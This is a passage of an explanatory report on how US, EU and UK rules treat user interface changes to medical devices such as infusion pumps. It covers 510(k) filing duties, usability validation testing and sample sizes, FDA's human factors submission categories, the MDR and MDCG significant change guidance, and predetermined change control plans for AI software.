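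The company's own answers indicated that it should file, so the decision did not depend on a fine judgment about the meaning of "significantly". The letter is weaker evidence that the update was dangerous. FDA says that such changes could affect alarms and drug delivery and might lead to an overdose, but it does not report that the new software injured anyone. FDA also blacked out the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the update changed what nurses see. Withdrawing the update would have been risky too, because the earlier software had the faults that led to the recall.

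### What falls outside these rules

The two guidances apply to devices that reach the market through a 510(k), and to some novel devices of low or moderate risk that FDA has authorised through a route called De Novo. In 2016 Congress excluded some health software from the legal definition of a device. The exclusions cover programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and have no connection to disease, and some programs that give clinicians recommendations, if the clinician can independently review the basis for each one. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify for the second exclusion. FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support and wellness products explains how the agency applies these limits.

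For such software, a change to the screen can decide whether the rules apply. If an update tidies the display by hiding the reasons for a recommendation, clinicians can no longer check that recommendation, and the program may become a regulated device. The maker would then have no cleared version to compare it with and would need authorisation for the product itself. A fitness app that begins to display warnings of heart disease could also become a regulated device. FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk software that meets the legal definition of a device, and the software guidance does not apply to those products.

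Many low-risk devices are exempt from the 510(k) requirement, so their makers can change the interface without filing, as long as the device stays within the terms of the exemption. If the device runs on software, the design rules still apply, and the maker must review, test and record the change.

The highest-risk devices, such as implanted defibrillators, go through premarket approval, a more demanding review governed by eCFR, Part 814. Their makers need FDA's approval before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. This threshold is lower than for a 510(k) device because the requirement doesn't include the word "significantly". Infusion pumps use the 510(k) route, but FDA's separate pump guidance takes precedence over the general one. FDA expects most pump modifications to need a filing, so a pump maker that enlarges the type on its screen should not rely on the sterilizer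 example.

All of these filing duties fall on companies that make or modify devices for sale. A hospital does not have to file anything when its staff start using an existing function in a new way. Nor does it have to file when it replaces one company's cleared pump with another's, even though its nurses must learn a new screen.

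## What usability tests for regulators can and cannot detect

A pump maker that redesigns its screen because nurses typed numbers into the wrong field has to check whether the new screen works, even if the change needs no new 510(k). It usually does this with a usability test, in which people similar to the real users carry out tasks on the device while observers note what goes wrong. These tests are good at finding confusing designs but tend to miss rare slips, largely because so few people take part.

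### From a list of tasks to a final test

Under IEC 62366-1, the maker first describes who will use the device, where and for what purpose. It then identifies interface features that affect safety, errors that users might make, and hazardous situations that could follow. It writes these up as scenarios and chooses which ones to test. It tries out early versions of the interface in *formative evaluations* during design and ends with a *summative evaluation* of the finished design. If the maker has followed this process, the device is presumed under the standard to be usable enough to be safe, unless objective evidence shows otherwise. Such evidence may appear only after the device goes on sale.

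FDA's human factors guidance describes much the same process, with more detail on the final test. The maker first divides use of the device into tasks. For a home glucose meter, FDA lists seven, from putting the test strip into the meter to deciding what to do about the reading. For each task, the maker identifies what errors people could make and what harm might result. Tasks where an error could cause serious harm are critical tasks. On the redesigned pump, typing the infusion rate into the right field is a critical task.

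FDA wants makers to remove a danger through design if they can, add protection such as an interlock or an alert if they cannot, and rely on warnings and training last. For example, giving two connectors shapes that do not fit each other's ports is better than labeling them. Formative evaluations help the maker choose between such options. They can be small and informal, with mock-ups in place of devices and company employees as participants. If a maker skips them and then finds design flaws in the final test, FDA considers that test a formative evaluation, and the maker has to correct the design and test again.

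FDA calls the final test a human factors validation test. Participants carry out every critical task on the final interface, under conditions close to those of real use. They should live in the United States, because clinical habits and units of measurement differ elsewhere, and they should not work for the device's maker. They receive the same training as real users, then wait an hour or even several days before the test, because people forget what they have learned. The manual is within reach if it would be in real use, but testers don't tell participants to read it. Observers must not ask participants to think aloud, because people don't do that when they use the device on a ward. Afterwards, an interviewer asks each participant about every error and every "close call", in which someone made a mistake but recovered in time.

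When a manufacturer changes a device already on sale, it can limit the test to the tasks the change affects. If the change is meant to fix a known use problem, FDA also suggests showing participants the old and new versions and asking whether the new one is better and whether it could cause other difficulties. The answers are useful, but they are opinions, and FDA notes that people sometimes don't notice their own errors.

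Old habits will show up in the test only if people who have them take part. FDA asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, meaning groups whose characteristics would probably affect how they use the device. These characteristics include experience with the particular device. A maker that moves a familiar key therefore has good reason to test 15 nurses who know the old layout and 15 who don't, although FDA does not spell this out.

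### Why FDA sets no pass mark

FDA does not accept numerical pass criteria for usability tests, such as 90% of new users programming an infusion pump in under five minutes, according to slides for a National Academies board on human-systems integration. The slides describe manufacturers as trying to "game the system" by beating their own targets without explaining the failures that observers had seen. FDA does accept numerical limits based on statistics for sterility and drug stability.

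FDA wants the maker to find the cause of each error in a usability test and decide whether a better design would prevent it. In a hypothetical FDA example, three participants start to purge an infusion line (flush fluid through it) while it is still connected to the patient. They say in interviews that the purge options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error report the same confusion. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again, and the problem does not recur. If 15 people had taken part in the first test, 80% would have done the task correctly, so the potentially fatal screen would have met a pass mark of 80%.

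A frequent error can also be acceptable. In another of FDA's examples, several people testing a blood glucose meter skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They had read the warning and understood the risk of infection, but using the wipe was "just not how I do it". FDA accepts the remaining risk because the meter's benefits outweigh it and a different interface would probably not change this behaviour.

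*A Novel Digital Pill System for Medication Adherence Measurement and Reporting* describes a validation study in which 17 people used a system that records when a patient has swallowed a pill. They completed 196 of 201 scenarios, and errors happened only on a participant's first attempt. A team then reviewed the risk of each use-related finding and concluded that the device needed no changes.

Judging the causes of failures instead of counting them gives the maker's analysts a lot of discretion. For example, they may attribute an error to the artificial conditions of the test. FDA's sample analysis does this for a participant who fails to check an expiry date because he did not expect expired parts in a test, and it calls for no redesign. That is generous, since a nurse who takes a part from a hospital cupboard probably doesn't expect it to have expired either. FDA warns that if a report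 contains many such explanations, the maker may have to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

### What 15 people can reveal

Suppose a flaw in the screen causes a share *p* of users to make an error. Each participant then has a 1 − *p* chance of avoiding it. If participants are independent, the chance that all 15 avoid the error is (1 − *p*)^15, and the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15.

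| Share of users who make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 people | Chance with 100 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 99% | nearly 100% | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 54% | 99% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 10% | 2,995 |

The case for 15 participants looks strongest in the top row. *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* takes its figures from the technical report that accompanies IEC 62366-1. The study assumes that each user has a 25% chance of running into a problem, a rate few makers would accept for a pump. At that rate, the chance of seeing the problem is 76% with five people and 99% with 15.

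If none of the 15 participants in a test makes a particular error, the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

FDA's minimum of 15 participants comes from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying computer skills used one piece of software. Random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and the worst group found 90%. Groups of five found about 86% on average, so most of these problems must have been common. The known problems included only those that at least one of the 60 people met, so missing any other problem did not lower a group's percentage.

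FDA acknowledges that the assumptions behind published estimates, such as an equal chance for every participant to meet a problem, do not reflect the real world. It calls 15 participants a practical minimum and says that some types of device may need more. Others have since quoted the published estimates as if they applied to any device. *Human factors validation study of an artificial neural network‑based preoperative decision‑support tool*, which concerns software for breast cancer surgery, justifies its sample size on the ground that 20 people can identify at least 95% of usability problems. Faulkner's experiment showed this only for the software she tested.

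In *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, Borsci, Macredie and colleagues reviewed FDA's figure of 15 participants. *Usability Assessment of an Innovative Device in Infusion Therapy*, a study of a new type of syringe, reports their view that no fixed number makes a test reliable, because the number needed depends on how well the participants reveal problems.

*Usability vulnerabilities of elderly adults in at-home COVID-19 self-test kits* describes a larger test, in which 303 people in South Korea tried three kits, with about 100 people per kit. Of these participants, 52 made at least one use error, and the share ranged from 11% for one kit to 21% for another. If 11% is the true rate for the better kit, a test with 15 people would have an 18% chance of recording no errors. Only four of the 303 participants were in their seventies, so even a test this large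 can leave an age group poorly covered.

A maker can also choose the size of its test based on cost. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* describes a method that adds participants as long as the maker's expected savings from finding errors before sale exceed the cost of testing another person. For a needle-free adrenaline injector, the method used results from the first 20 participants to calculate an optimal sample size of 100. The method counts the maker's losses, so the optimal size would probably be larger if it counted everything patients stand to lose.

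### Rare errors and rare situations

A small usability test is unlikely to reveal a rare error, even a fatal one. If one nurse in a thousand would misprogram a dose on the new screen, a test with 15 nurses has a 1.5% chance of showing it. If the same rate applied to every infusion, a hospital group that programs 100,000 infusions a year could expect about 100 such errors.

FDA replies that a validation test is mainly qualitative. It is meant to find the part of the interface that causes an error so that the maker can improve it, and it does not measure how often the error happens.

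The reply has some merit, because a rare accident can come from a common misunderstanding in a rare situation. Suppose a line carrying a vital drug becomes blocked near the bag once in 10,000 infusions, and three nurses in ten misread the alarm message. Only three infusions in 100,000 would go wrong for this reason, so watching 15 ordinary infusions would probably not reveal the problem. But if the maker stages the blockage for 15 nurses, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them misreads the message. FDA therefore asks makers to test unusual scenarios when errors in them could cause serious harm.

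Interviews also make the test more likely to reveal a flaw than the formula predicts. Suppose one nurse in ten would make an error, and one in five would either make it or mention the confusion behind it. With 15 nurses, adding interviews raises the chance of learning about the flaw from 79% to 96%.

Staging a situation does not help when the slip itself is rare, as when a decimal key occasionally fails to register while the nurse is looking at the keypad. The maker could instead plant the fault, a method used in the 2011 keypad experiment. If the test pump drops the decimal point once for each participant, the maker can learn whether people notice or a dose limit stops them.

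A maker cannot test a situation that it has not imagined. FDA concedes that infrequent but hazardous scenarios can be hard to identify. The two loops in Panama were one such scenario. Newly trained test participants would probably have typed too slowly to trigger the Therac-25 fault at Tyler.

### How much of the evidence FDA wants to see

FDA has asked for usability data in some filings for years, but makers of 510(k) devices could not always tell whether theirs needed a test. In 2016 FDA drafted a list of high-priority device types. In December 2022 it replaced the list with a draft flowchart for devices in general. It published the final version on May 29, 2026, and announced it in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026). FDA has applied this nonbinding guidance to new filings since August 1. The guidance covers 510(k)s as well as the routes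 for novel and high-risk devices.

The flowchart has four decision points, which lead to one of three categories.

| Point | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is this a change to an existing device? | Go to B | Go to C |
| B | Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, place of use, training or labelling? | Go to C | Category 1 |
| C | Does it create a critical task or affect an existing one? (For a new device, are there any critical tasks?) | Go to D | Category 2 |
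| D | Given the history and complexity of the interface and the existing risk controls, should FDA see validation test data? | Category 3 | Category 2 |

In Category 1, the maker submits a conclusion and a short summary. In Category 2, it adds a description of the users, the interface and any known use problems, and explains why FDA does not need a validation test. In Category 3, it submits a full report, including a risk analysis of each task and the results of the validation test.

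Fiala and Maiorana's (2026) slides for an FDA town hall, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, present two changes to an implanted infusion pump that a physician programs from outside the body. In one, the maker enlarges the pump's drug reservoir. The labelling and the software have to give the new volume, so the answer at point B is yes. But the drug's concentration, the dose calculation and the way the physician programs the pump stay the same, so the maker answers no at point C and the filing falls in Category 2.

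In the other example, the maker replaces the programmer's monochrome screen with a small colour touchscreen that has new menu icons. The change affects critical tasks, the interface is complex, and the device has a history of use errors. The filing falls in Category 3, and FDA expects a new validation test.

The category depends on whether the physician has to do a critical task differently, not on the engineering effort, even though a larger reservoir may well be harder to build than a new screen is to program. Classifying the reservoir change still requires a careful analysis of tasks. If a clinic treats patients with both sizes of pump, its staff might enter the old volume after filling the new reservoir. A maker that considered entering the volume a critical task would have to go on to point D.

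Point D leaves the most room for judgement. In another example, the maker of a new spring-loaded lancet for drawing blood acknowledges that the device involves critical tasks but can still omit test data, because the interface is simple and similar to others on the market. In FDA's transcript of the town hall (2026), Maiorana explains that the factors have no fixed order of importance and that FDA has not tried to define a complex interface, since the same device may be harder to use at home than in a hospital. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes That Will Affect Your Next FDA Submission*, an article from a consultancy, lists several circumstances that favour a test, including new recalls or complaints traced to use error and known problems with the type of device, as with infusion pumps. The pump maker that separates two confusing fields would therefore probably fall into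 Category 3 if it has to file.

If a maker wants to avoid a usability test for a change that affects critical tasks, FDA asks for objective evidence that the existing risk controls still work, according to *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026). A history of safe use can be good evidence. For rare errors it can be better than a test, because it may cover millions of uses instead of 15 people. But hospitals often record design problems as user error, so a small number of complaints does not prove that a screen is safe. The history also comes from the old layout, so it is least useful for the parts of the screen that have changed.

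### Fewer requests or more tests

FDA's 2022 draft of the same title did not include point D. It put every filing for a change that affected a critical task straight into Category 3. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, an article on the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) writes that this appeared to increase the number of filings that would need test data. She sees point D as FDA's answer to this concern. In its own notice, FDA says that it added risk-based factors in response to comments.

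FDA hopes that clear categories will reduce how often its reviewers have to ask makers for more information. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, also expects less work for makers. She directs research at Emergo by UL, a consultancy, and says her team had often persuaded FDA to accept a justification instead of a new test. The guidance makes this option official and lets makers refer to data they have already submitted.

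Lenz is less sure. Makers now choose their category in a section of FDA's electronic filing form, which makes usability a focus of every review, and she thinks more makers may end up having to run a validation test. In her experience, reviewers expect to see the results of any usability study, so a company that files under Category 2 should be ready to provide them.

Both predictions could come true, because a maker that is unsure how a reviewer will judge its answer at point D may decide that testing 15 people is safer than arguing. FDA would then send fewer questions, and makers would run more tests. Before filing, a maker can reduce the uncertainty by asking FDA about the category or sending it a draft test plan. *What Is IEC 62366?*, a page by the software vendor Jama Software, warns that a file can satisfy every activity in the international standard's process and still draw a deficiency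 letter from FDA.

The categories determine only what a maker sends to FDA. At the town hall, Fiala confirmed that a device in Category 1 must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar one in Category 3. The guidance also doesn't determine whether a change needs a filing. ISO 13485 still requires a maker to include usability among its design requirements, and the maker's own procedures must say when to run a validation test. Lenz notes that FDA recommends keeping human factors records even when a maker does not submit them, and she expects that inspectors may look at them more closely.

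## European rules and change plans approved in advance

A manufacturer that sells the same pump in the United States and the European Union has to decide separately for each market how to handle a new screen. In the EU, it pays a notified body for certification and is subject to a regulation that explicitly mentions use error.

### What EU law requires of an interface

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has applied since May 26, 2021. Its Annex I lists safety requirements for every device. Section 5 of that annex requires makers to reduce as far as possible the risks of use error that come from the device's ergonomic features and the place where people will use it, and to consider the users' knowledge, experience, training and physical condition. Like FDA, the EU ranks safer design first among safeguards and warnings last.

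This duty is legally binding, while FDA's human factors guidance only makes recommendations. "As far as possible" is also a stricter goal than an acceptable level of risk, although neither sets a numerical limit. Every version a maker sells has to meet Annex I, so the duty applies equally to a redesigned screen and the original. The annex does not prescribe a test, and makers usually show compliance by following the usability standard, IEC 62366-1.

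### How a notified body approves a change

The amount of outside checking depends on the device's risk class, which runs from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Makers of most class I devices certify their own products, so no notified body approves a change to the screen. For class III devices and most class IIb implants, the notified body examines each device's technical file and issues a certificate. The maker then needs approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or the device needs a new assessment. This rule is not limited to changes that could have a significant effect, so on paper it covers more changes than the US rule for 510(k) devices.

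Most infusion pumps are class IIb devices that are not implants. For these, the notified body approves the maker's quality system and examines the files of a sample of devices. The maker must report planned substantial changes to its quality system or product range. For a change to a single pump, their contract sets out what the maker must report and how the notified body will judge whether the change is significant. Two makers with different notified bodies could therefore face different demands for the same new screen. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to reform the MDR, lists "diverging practices across the EU" among the problems with certification.

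The MDR deals with interface changes most directly in its rules on identification numbers. A maker of software that is a device in its own right must give it a new device identifier if a change affects its performance, its safety or the way people interpret its data. The regulation lists new user interfaces as an example of such changes. Bug fixes and usability improvements that do not concern safety need only a new production number. These rules do not determine who approves a change, but a maker that assigns a new identifier because of a new interface will find it hard to argue to its notified body that the change is trivial.

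### A chart for older devices

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of member state representatives and chaired by a Commission official, gives more detailed advice on interfaces. Its *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), also known as MDCG 2020-3 revision 1, covers only "legacy devices", which are devices certified or declared compliant under the older EU directives that makers may keep selling for a limited time. The period ends on December 31, 2027 for class III devices and many class IIb implants, and on December 31, 2028 for others, including most infusion pumps. The guidance is not legally binding and does not apply to changes in devices certified under the MDR.

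The maker of a legacy device loses this extra time if it makes a significant change to the device's design or intended purpose. Notified bodies may no longer issue certificates under the old directives, so the maker would have to get the changed pump certified under the MDR before selling it. Makers therefore have a strong reason to keep a mediocre screen until they are ready to get the whole device certified.

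For a software change, the maker works through a chart with five questions, and a single "yes" makes the change significant:

- Does it bring a new operating system or component, or a major change to one?
- Does it change the software's architecture, database structure or algorithm?
- Does an automatic control loop replace something the user had to enter?
- Does it bring a new user interface, a new medical feature, a new way of connecting to other devices or a new presentation of data?
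- Does it make the balance of benefit and risk worse?

MDCG's examples narrow the fourth question, which seems to cover every visible change. New languages, layouts or graphics are not significant as long as they don't harm usability or add functions. The same goes for a maker's new logo, colours or fonts. A maker may also display data that the device already held and the original assessment covered, or let clinicians choose among units a blood oxygen monitor already offers.

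By contrast, a change is significant if it presents medical data in a new format, dimension or unit of measurement, or replaces a keyboard with a touchscreen or a wireless remote control. A software change is also significant if it makes users read or interpret data differently than in the previous version, in a way that could alter a patient's treatment.

Layout and format are hard to tell apart. Moving a glucose reading from the top of the screen to the bottom changes the layout, while replacing the number with a coloured gauge changes the format. Replacing a table of readings with a graph could count as either, and MDCG lists a new "reporting format" among the changes that are not significant. The example about treatment is the most useful guide in such cases because it depends on what the clinician might do differently.

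That example also compares the update with the previous version, which comes closer to measuring what nurses have to relearn than FDA's comparison with the last cleared version. The update that swaps "confirm" and "cancel" changes only the layout, so it is not significant if it doesn't harm usability. But an experienced nurse pressing the old position would be evidence that it does. MDCG makes the maker responsible for providing evidence and justification, so it is not enough for the maker to call the swap a new layout.

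A notified body usually checks the maker's decision on whether a change is significant, either before release or during its regular surveillance. If it agrees that the change is not significant, it may confirm in a letter that the old certificate remains valid. But some legacy devices never had a notified body. For example, a health app that was in class I under the old directive may now need one because the MDR puts much software in a higher class. Until the app has its new certificate, its maker judges the changes itself and may write its own statement listing them. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

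### The same changes under US and European guidance

FDA and MDCG agree on the clearest cases, and they often reach the same result on alarms, though for different reasons. The table lists some of FDA's examples alongside the result that MDCG's guidance suggests for an older device.

| Change | FDA | MDCG, older devices |
|---|---|---|
| Larger type, same content and layout | Document to file | Not significant if usability does not suffer |
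| New company logo | Document to file | Not significant |
| Repair of a coding error to match the specification | Document to file | Not significant |
| One occlusion alarm becomes two | New 510(k) | Probably significant, as an added alarm |
| Snooze button on a low-risk dialysis alarm | Document to file | Probably significant, as a change in alarm handling |
| Four images at once instead of two | Document to file | Unclear, since it could be a layout or a new format |

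Both sets of rules allow a new font without outside approval, but under different conditions. Under FDA's rule about intent, larger type meant to prevent dangerous misreadings would probably need a filing. MDCG has no such rule, and its list of changes that are not significant includes a connector redesigned to make the device safer by preventing wrong connections.

MDCG covers alarms in its design chart, which a maker must also go through when it changes software. Silencing, removing or adding an alarm system is a significant change, and so is changing how the device handles an alarm, regardless of how severe the harm the alarm guards against is. FDA considers severity, so it can let the dialysis maker add a snooze button without a filing. The European rule is easier to apply, but it treats a change to a nuisance beep the same as a change to a warning that a vital drug has stopped flowing.

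MDCG is less strict about an alarm's physical parts. A maker may fit different speakers, change the size or shape of the alarm buttons, or add a red light to a sound-only alarm, unless the change worsens the balance of benefit and risk. A smaller silencing button could do so if it were harder to find in a dark ward.

European and FDA rules differ most on repairs to a misleading screen. Under MDCG's guidance, a change is generally not significant if it is part of a corrective action that a national authority has assessed and accepted. The maker may still have to submit the change to its notified body, but the device still qualifies for the transition period. FDA has no equivalent rule for a screen that meets its specification but misleads people.

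A flagged change has different consequences in the two systems, so comparing how many changes each one flags would be misleading. In the United States the maker files a new 510(k), while a European legacy device that changes significantly must be certified under a new and stricter law. When a European maker decides that a change is not significant, its notified body may still review it.

### Britain

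Great Britain left the EU before the MDR applied, and its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow the older directives. They contain almost the same duty to reduce use error as Annex I of the MDR. The MHRA guidance on human factors applies to "changes in user interfaces of existing products", but not to products already on the market that stay the same.

The agency expects the manufacturer to evaluate any change to a product, consider whether the risks call for more usability studies, and justify its decision in the technical file. It accepts that many interfaces will keep changing throughout a product's life. For older devices that never had a summative usability test, it recommends the usability standard's method for interfaces "of unknown provenance", in which the manufacturer analyses the risks of use and checks reports from the field to see whether the existing controls are adequate.

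The guidance is advisory, so a maker may show in another way that its device is safe to use. It has no chart that separates changes needing an Approved Body's agreement from those that don't. But it directs makers to the interface more directly than FDA's software questions do, so a maker that follows it will at least ask whether a new layout needs testing with users.

The 2002 regulations require a device that delivers substances to a patient to have a means of preventing or indicating any inadequate flow that could be dangerous. An infusion pump's occlusion alarm is such a means, so a British maker that rewrites the alarm must still meet this legal requirement, even if it ignores the advice on usability.

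### The Commission's plan to simplify the rules

The European Commission published its reform proposal, COM(2025) 1023, on December 16, 2025. Its evaluation of the current rules found that they had strengthened safety, but often at a cost out of proportion to the risk. The reform would keep notified bodies but change when manufacturers have to deal with them.

The Commission wants to put software, among other products, in lower risk classes. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now in class IIa or higher. If a program moves to class I, its maker generally no longer needs a notified body, so nobody outside the company would have to approve a new screen. The effect on infusion pumps would be smaller, because software that controls a device belongs to the same class as the device.

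Certificates now expire after five years at most. The Commission's proposal would also remove this fixed cycle, according to Trevino's September 2026 trade column, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. Recertification gives an outsider a chance to look at five years of small interface changes together. Without it, the periodic reviews would have to catch a "stop" key that has moved gradually across the screen over several updates.

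The proposal would also simplify the approval of changes. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, supports this "streamlined change control" and says that it and the open-ended certificates would reduce bureaucracy while keeping patients safe. It asked for targeted amendments to make the new rules work in practice.

The proposal would also change how the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices. The Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, which for devices would add to those in the MDR. The Commission would list the device rules in a different part of the Act's annex, so most of the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply to devices directly.

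The reform was not yet law in early December 2026. Oliver Schenk, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the text, had published a draft report by July, according to the International Diabetes Federation's statement *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026). By December 3 the Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position. Its amendments largely keep the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On December 8 the member states' health ministers approved their own negotiating position, known as a general approach, according to SigmaLive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). The Parliament and the ministers still have to agree on a single text.

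The two sides may differ on certificates. *MDR-Reform*, a statement from the German industry group Pharma Deutschland, welcomes improvements in the ministers' position but criticises it for keeping a duty to recertify.

The strongest objection to the reform comes from the TÜV association (TÜV-Verband), which represents German testing and certification companies. On the day of the committee's vote, it warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. In *Medizinprodukte*, the association repeated the warning about the ministers' position, although it welcomed some progress. It has a commercial interest, because several TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn fees from these checks. Its warning is also a prediction that is hard to test, because nobody publishes how many faulty changes notified bodies have stopped. But the concern is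 reasonable for software that notified bodies would no longer supervise at all, since an outsider may be the first person to notice a confusing screen.

The TÜV association suggests checking and charging makers less if they have a proven record of quality and safety, rather than lowering the requirements for everyone. FDA has already tried a version of this idea.

### FDA's attempt to vet the company

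In 2017 FDA began a pilot called the Software Precertification Program, or Pre-Cert, with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Roche, Samsung and Verily, Google's sister company for health. FDA planned to assess the developer before the product, looking at how the company handled patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility and cybersecurity, and whether it looked for problems before they caused harm. A company that passed could release some low-risk software without review and get a shorter review for the rest. FDA would monitor how the products performed in use.

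Precertification would have left more of the decision about interface changes to the maker. Under FDA's working model, a precertified company could have released minor changes without a review. A good development process makes bad releases less likely, particularly those with coding faults, which careful testing can find, but it is weaker evidence that a particular screen is safe to use.

FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons. It had no power to create a new route to market, so it had to use an existing one, De Novo, and few suitable products came through. It also could not make companies provide more information than the law already required, although the approach depended on seeing how they worked and how their products performed. FDA concluded that software might benefit from a new kind of regulation, but that Congress would have to change the law first.

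The pilot therefore did not show whether vetting developers is safe. It tested too few products to compare precertified companies with others, and it ended before any company could routinely use precertification to bring products to market.

### Plans approved in advance

Three months later, in December 2022, Congress gave FDA a narrower power by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on devices. FDA can now approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new 510(k) or, for the highest-risk devices, without a new approval. Pre-Cert would have relied on trust in the company, but under 515C FDA reviews each planned change once, before anyone has made it, so the plan must describe the change precisely enough for FDA to judge.

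The law covers devices of any kind, but FDA has developed the idea furthest for software that uses AI. Developers often retrain an AI model on new data, and a filing each time would be slow. In guidance finalised in December 2024, FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The maker first describes each intended change specifically enough that someone could verify it. Then it sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update, including the criteria the new version must meet. Finally, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

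Suitable changes include retraining a model to make it more accurate, accepting images from another manufacturer's scanner, and adapting the software to a group of patients for whom it performed poorly. The device must keep its intended use. If a new version does not meet the criteria, the maker may not release it under the plan. If the maker departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must file as usual. FDA recommends telling users in the labelling that the device has a plan, because its behaviour may change while they are using it.

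FDA described an example in a 2019 discussion paper, before the law existed. A program for intensive care reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms without missing more real ones. If the retrained version meets the targets, the maker can release it without a new review. If the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker has to go back to FDA, because the plan did not include that claim.

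The retraining leaves the nurse's screen the same but changes when the alarm sounds. This changes a risk control against serious harm, and without a plan it would probably need a new 510(k). Baxter's update showed that fixing missed alarms can cause false ones, so a plan for an alarm should set limits for both.

Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the first assessment. In 2023, the MHRA, FDA and Canada's health department published shared principles for change plans. Under these principles, plans should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users.

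### Can a plan include a new screen?

Section 515C doesn't exclude changes to the user interface, so a maker may propose them in a change plan. A plan could cover a version for a larger display, a new language, or an optional view of measurements that the device already calculates. But FDA's examples for AI devices mostly concern the model's inputs and performance, and a new layout fits the format less well.

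Changes to the user interface are hard to approve in advance partly because it is difficult to set criteria for them. A maker can promise that a retrained model will find at least 95% of unstable patients in a set of test cases, but FDA accepts no comparable pass mark for a usability test. A maker could write into its plan that it will test 15 nurses from each group and redesign the screen if an error comes from the layout. But the maker would then decide alone, after the test, what had caused each error, and outside review is meant to check that kind of judgement.

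A plan is most useful for changes that are too risky to record only in the maker's own files and predictable enough to describe beforehand. Few interface changes meet both conditions. Adding a language or a new font usually needs no filing, so a plan saves nothing. A redesign that responds to complaints is likely to need a filing, but the maker usually can't describe it until the complaints arrive. The pump maker that separates two confusing fields could have used a plan only if it had foreseen the confusion when it last filed, and in that case it should have fixed the screen before selling the pump.

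## Where the burden outweighs the benefit

If a pump maker did not foresee that nurses would confuse the two fields, it has to file a 510(k) and wait for clearance before fixing them. In the meantime, nurses keep typing numbers into the wrong field, which may injure patients. The filing also costs the maker money.

### Fees, review times and surveys

For the year that began on October 1, 2026, FDA charges $28,653 to review a 510(k), or $7,163 if the maker qualifies as a small business, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The fee is the same for a Special 510(k), a shorter filing for changes to a maker's own device. This is a minor expense for a large pump maker, but a small one has a reason to save up several changes and file them together.

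Delay usually matters more than the fee. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives review times for 510(k)s that makers filed in the year to September 2025. On average, FDA worked on a filing for 75.6 days and the maker spent 65.7 days answering questions, 141 days in all. In the office that reviews general hospital devices, the average was 155 days, and a fifth of the decisions took 257 days or more. FDA still met its 90-day goal for 98% of filings, because it doesn't count the days the maker spends preparing answers.

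FDA and the industry also share a goal for total time, which FDA reports they missed for fiscal year 2024 filings. MedTech Dive reports that a draft agreement would lower that goal from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032, and that analysts at the investment bank BTIG put the average for the first half of 2026 at about 156 days.

These averages cover every kind of 510(k), including those for new products, so a changed screen may be cleared faster. They also leave out the months a maker spends preparing the filing.

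FDA cleared 3,234 of the filings from that year and rejected 143, while makers withdrew or abandoned 386. Reviewers may find more faults than the number of rejections suggests, because filings went through 1.7 rounds of review on average and a maker can correct a fault between rounds. FDA does not publish how many faults makers corrected this way, which is the figure needed to judge the benefit of the 141 days.

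Surveys of manufacturers show widespread frustration, mostly from people with a stake in the answer. *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Denend, 2010) compared US and European timelines using answers from more than 200 companies. A national association of device makers and one of venture capital firms supported the survey, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data. *New 510(k) Study Outlines Challenges and Opportunities* (MPO, 2011), a trade magazine article, described a 2011 survey in which 76% of respondents found the requirements for preparing a 510(k) unclear. Respondents also reported that FDA had changed the lead reviewer on about 14% of their submissions, and 60% of those affected felt that the change had harmed the review.

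A third survey, for the Minnesota Medical Device Alliance, found that 64% of device makers were dissatisfied with FDA's handling of 510(k)s (FDAnews, *Survey*, 2012). A public relations firm ran it, and nearly 200 people answered, about half of them regulatory staff. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so 64% may overstate dissatisfaction across the industry.

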